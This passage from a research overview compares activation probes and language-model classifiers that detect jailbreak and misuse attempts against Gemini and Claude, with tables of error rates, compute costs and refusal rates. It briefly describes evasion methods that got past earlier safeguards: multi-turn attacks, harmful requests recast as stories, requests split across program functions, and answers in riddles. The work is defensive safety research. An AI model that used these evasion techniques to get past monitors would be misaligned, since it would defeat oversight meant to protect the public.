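Here $v_j$ is the harm score of token j and $a_j$ is a weight for its importance. The probe learns to compute both from the token's hidden state. A harmful passage fills a whole window, but a single odd token usually shares its window with nine normal ones.

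The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified each prompt as harmful or harmless. The first three rows give the share of harmless prompts flagged, and the rest give the share of attacks missed.

| | Average of all tokens | Weighted average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest ten-token window | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
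| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
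| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The window probe solves most of the long-input problem, although its training data contained no long prompts. The weighted-average probe worked about as well when trained on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe of similar accuracy that also takes maxima.

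Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to a Gemini classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but the probes' accuracy depends on the attack. The window probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, but about twice as many of the multi-turn attacks and rewritten stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the stories by turning each harmful request into a narrative, so an attacker could easily produce more. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

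They report that these findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. This doesn't establish which design Google deployed. The error rates in the table come from test sets, not live traffic.

### A cheap screen followed by a costly check

Even the window probe would raise too many false alarms for a service to refuse every prompt it flags. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about one flag in nine would be correct. Using a language model to judge every prompt might help, but could double the cost of the service if the judge is as capable as the protected model.

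A two-stage system uses both. The cheap probe screens every prompt, and the costly classifier reads only those that the probe passes on. If the probe costs $c_1$ per prompt, the classifier costs $c_2$, and the probe passes on a share p, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

A false alarm from the probe now triggers one extra check instead of a refusal, so the operator can set the probe's threshold low. A low threshold is necessary because the classifier never checks an attack that the probe misses.

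*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), an earlier study from Anthropic, combined a probe with a language model. According to Kramár and colleagues, the combination achieved most of the language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone.

Google's version has two thresholds. The probe alone classifies prompts with very low or very high scores, and only those in between go to Gemini. With Flash as the second stage, the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, but the margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The combination is clearly cheaper than running Flash on every prompt. The paper puts its cost at about a fiftieth as much, but the exact saving is unclear because the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

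Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, shows how much the first stage matters. An earlier version screened every conversation with a small language model and passed about 10% to the main classifier. The small model used about a third as much compute as the main one. The newer version screens with a probe instead and passes on 5.5%. The table applies those figures to a million conversations, counting one run of the main classifier as one unit of compute.

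| | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads everything | – | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Small language model, then classifier | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | Almost 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |

Replacing the small model with a probe cuts total compute by a factor of about eight, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. In the earlier version, the first stage used 77% of the compute because it ran on everything, even though each check used little.

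### Anthropic's probe

Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike most of the detectors in the academic papers, it checks the model's answer as well as the prompt. Attackers had found ways past Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which checked prompts and answers separately. For example, they scattered a harmful request across functions in a program and had the model reassemble it, or had the model answer in riddles that made no sense without the prompt.

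The probe reads the hidden states of all layers and updates its score with each token of the answer, so it can raise an alarm partway through. Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ at token t, and weight the training error there by

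$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'})}.$$

Tokens with low scores get little weight, so training doesn't penalise the probe for rating the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. In a conversation labelled harmless, the highest scores get the most weight, which trains the probe to avoid isolated false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to jailbreak the model. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and better than probes that read fewer layers. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse prompts by itself.

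The probe and the classifier also make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. When the probe passes a conversation on to the classifier, the final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's.

### Results on real traffic

The table compares four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

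| | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe-based system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the second row. Some of that saving comes from a newer classifier model and faster software, which had already cut the classifier's compute to about a third.

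Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its original classifiers to 0.05%. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and the two intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

They also call the final system the most robust. Testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but that isn't enough to show it, because at the previous version's rate, that many attempts would produce one or none about half the time. The stronger evidence is that testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the main programme hadn't found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

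The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that, so it is about a hundred times lower than the 5% common in academic papers. But the comparison favors Anthropic's system because it covers only a few kinds of weapon, and ordinary conversations rarely involve anything close to that subject. A detector for every kind of harm has many more chances to flag a harmless query.

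Cunningham and colleagues write that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The traffic figures come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system ran on real conversations without its decisions affecting users.

### Refusal loss and weight gradients in deployed systems

Both companies' systems rely on hidden states, and neither uses a refusal loss or gradients on the weights. Hu and colleagues host a public demonstration of Gradient Cuff, so people can use it online, but this doesn't show that a large service could afford to run it.

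A two-stage system could reduce Gradient Cuff's average delay. If a probe passed on 5.5% of prompts for a second check, as Anthropic's does, and Gradient Cuff took 11.2 times the normal answer time on each of them, the average delay across all prompts would be about 0.6 of a normal answer time. Hu and colleagues didn't test this combination. It would make sense only if Gradient Cuff caught attacks that a language-model classifier missed, as it did with Base64 requests on Llama 2. Otherwise the classifier would be the better second stage, because processing the prompt once takes much less computation than sampling 110 answers.
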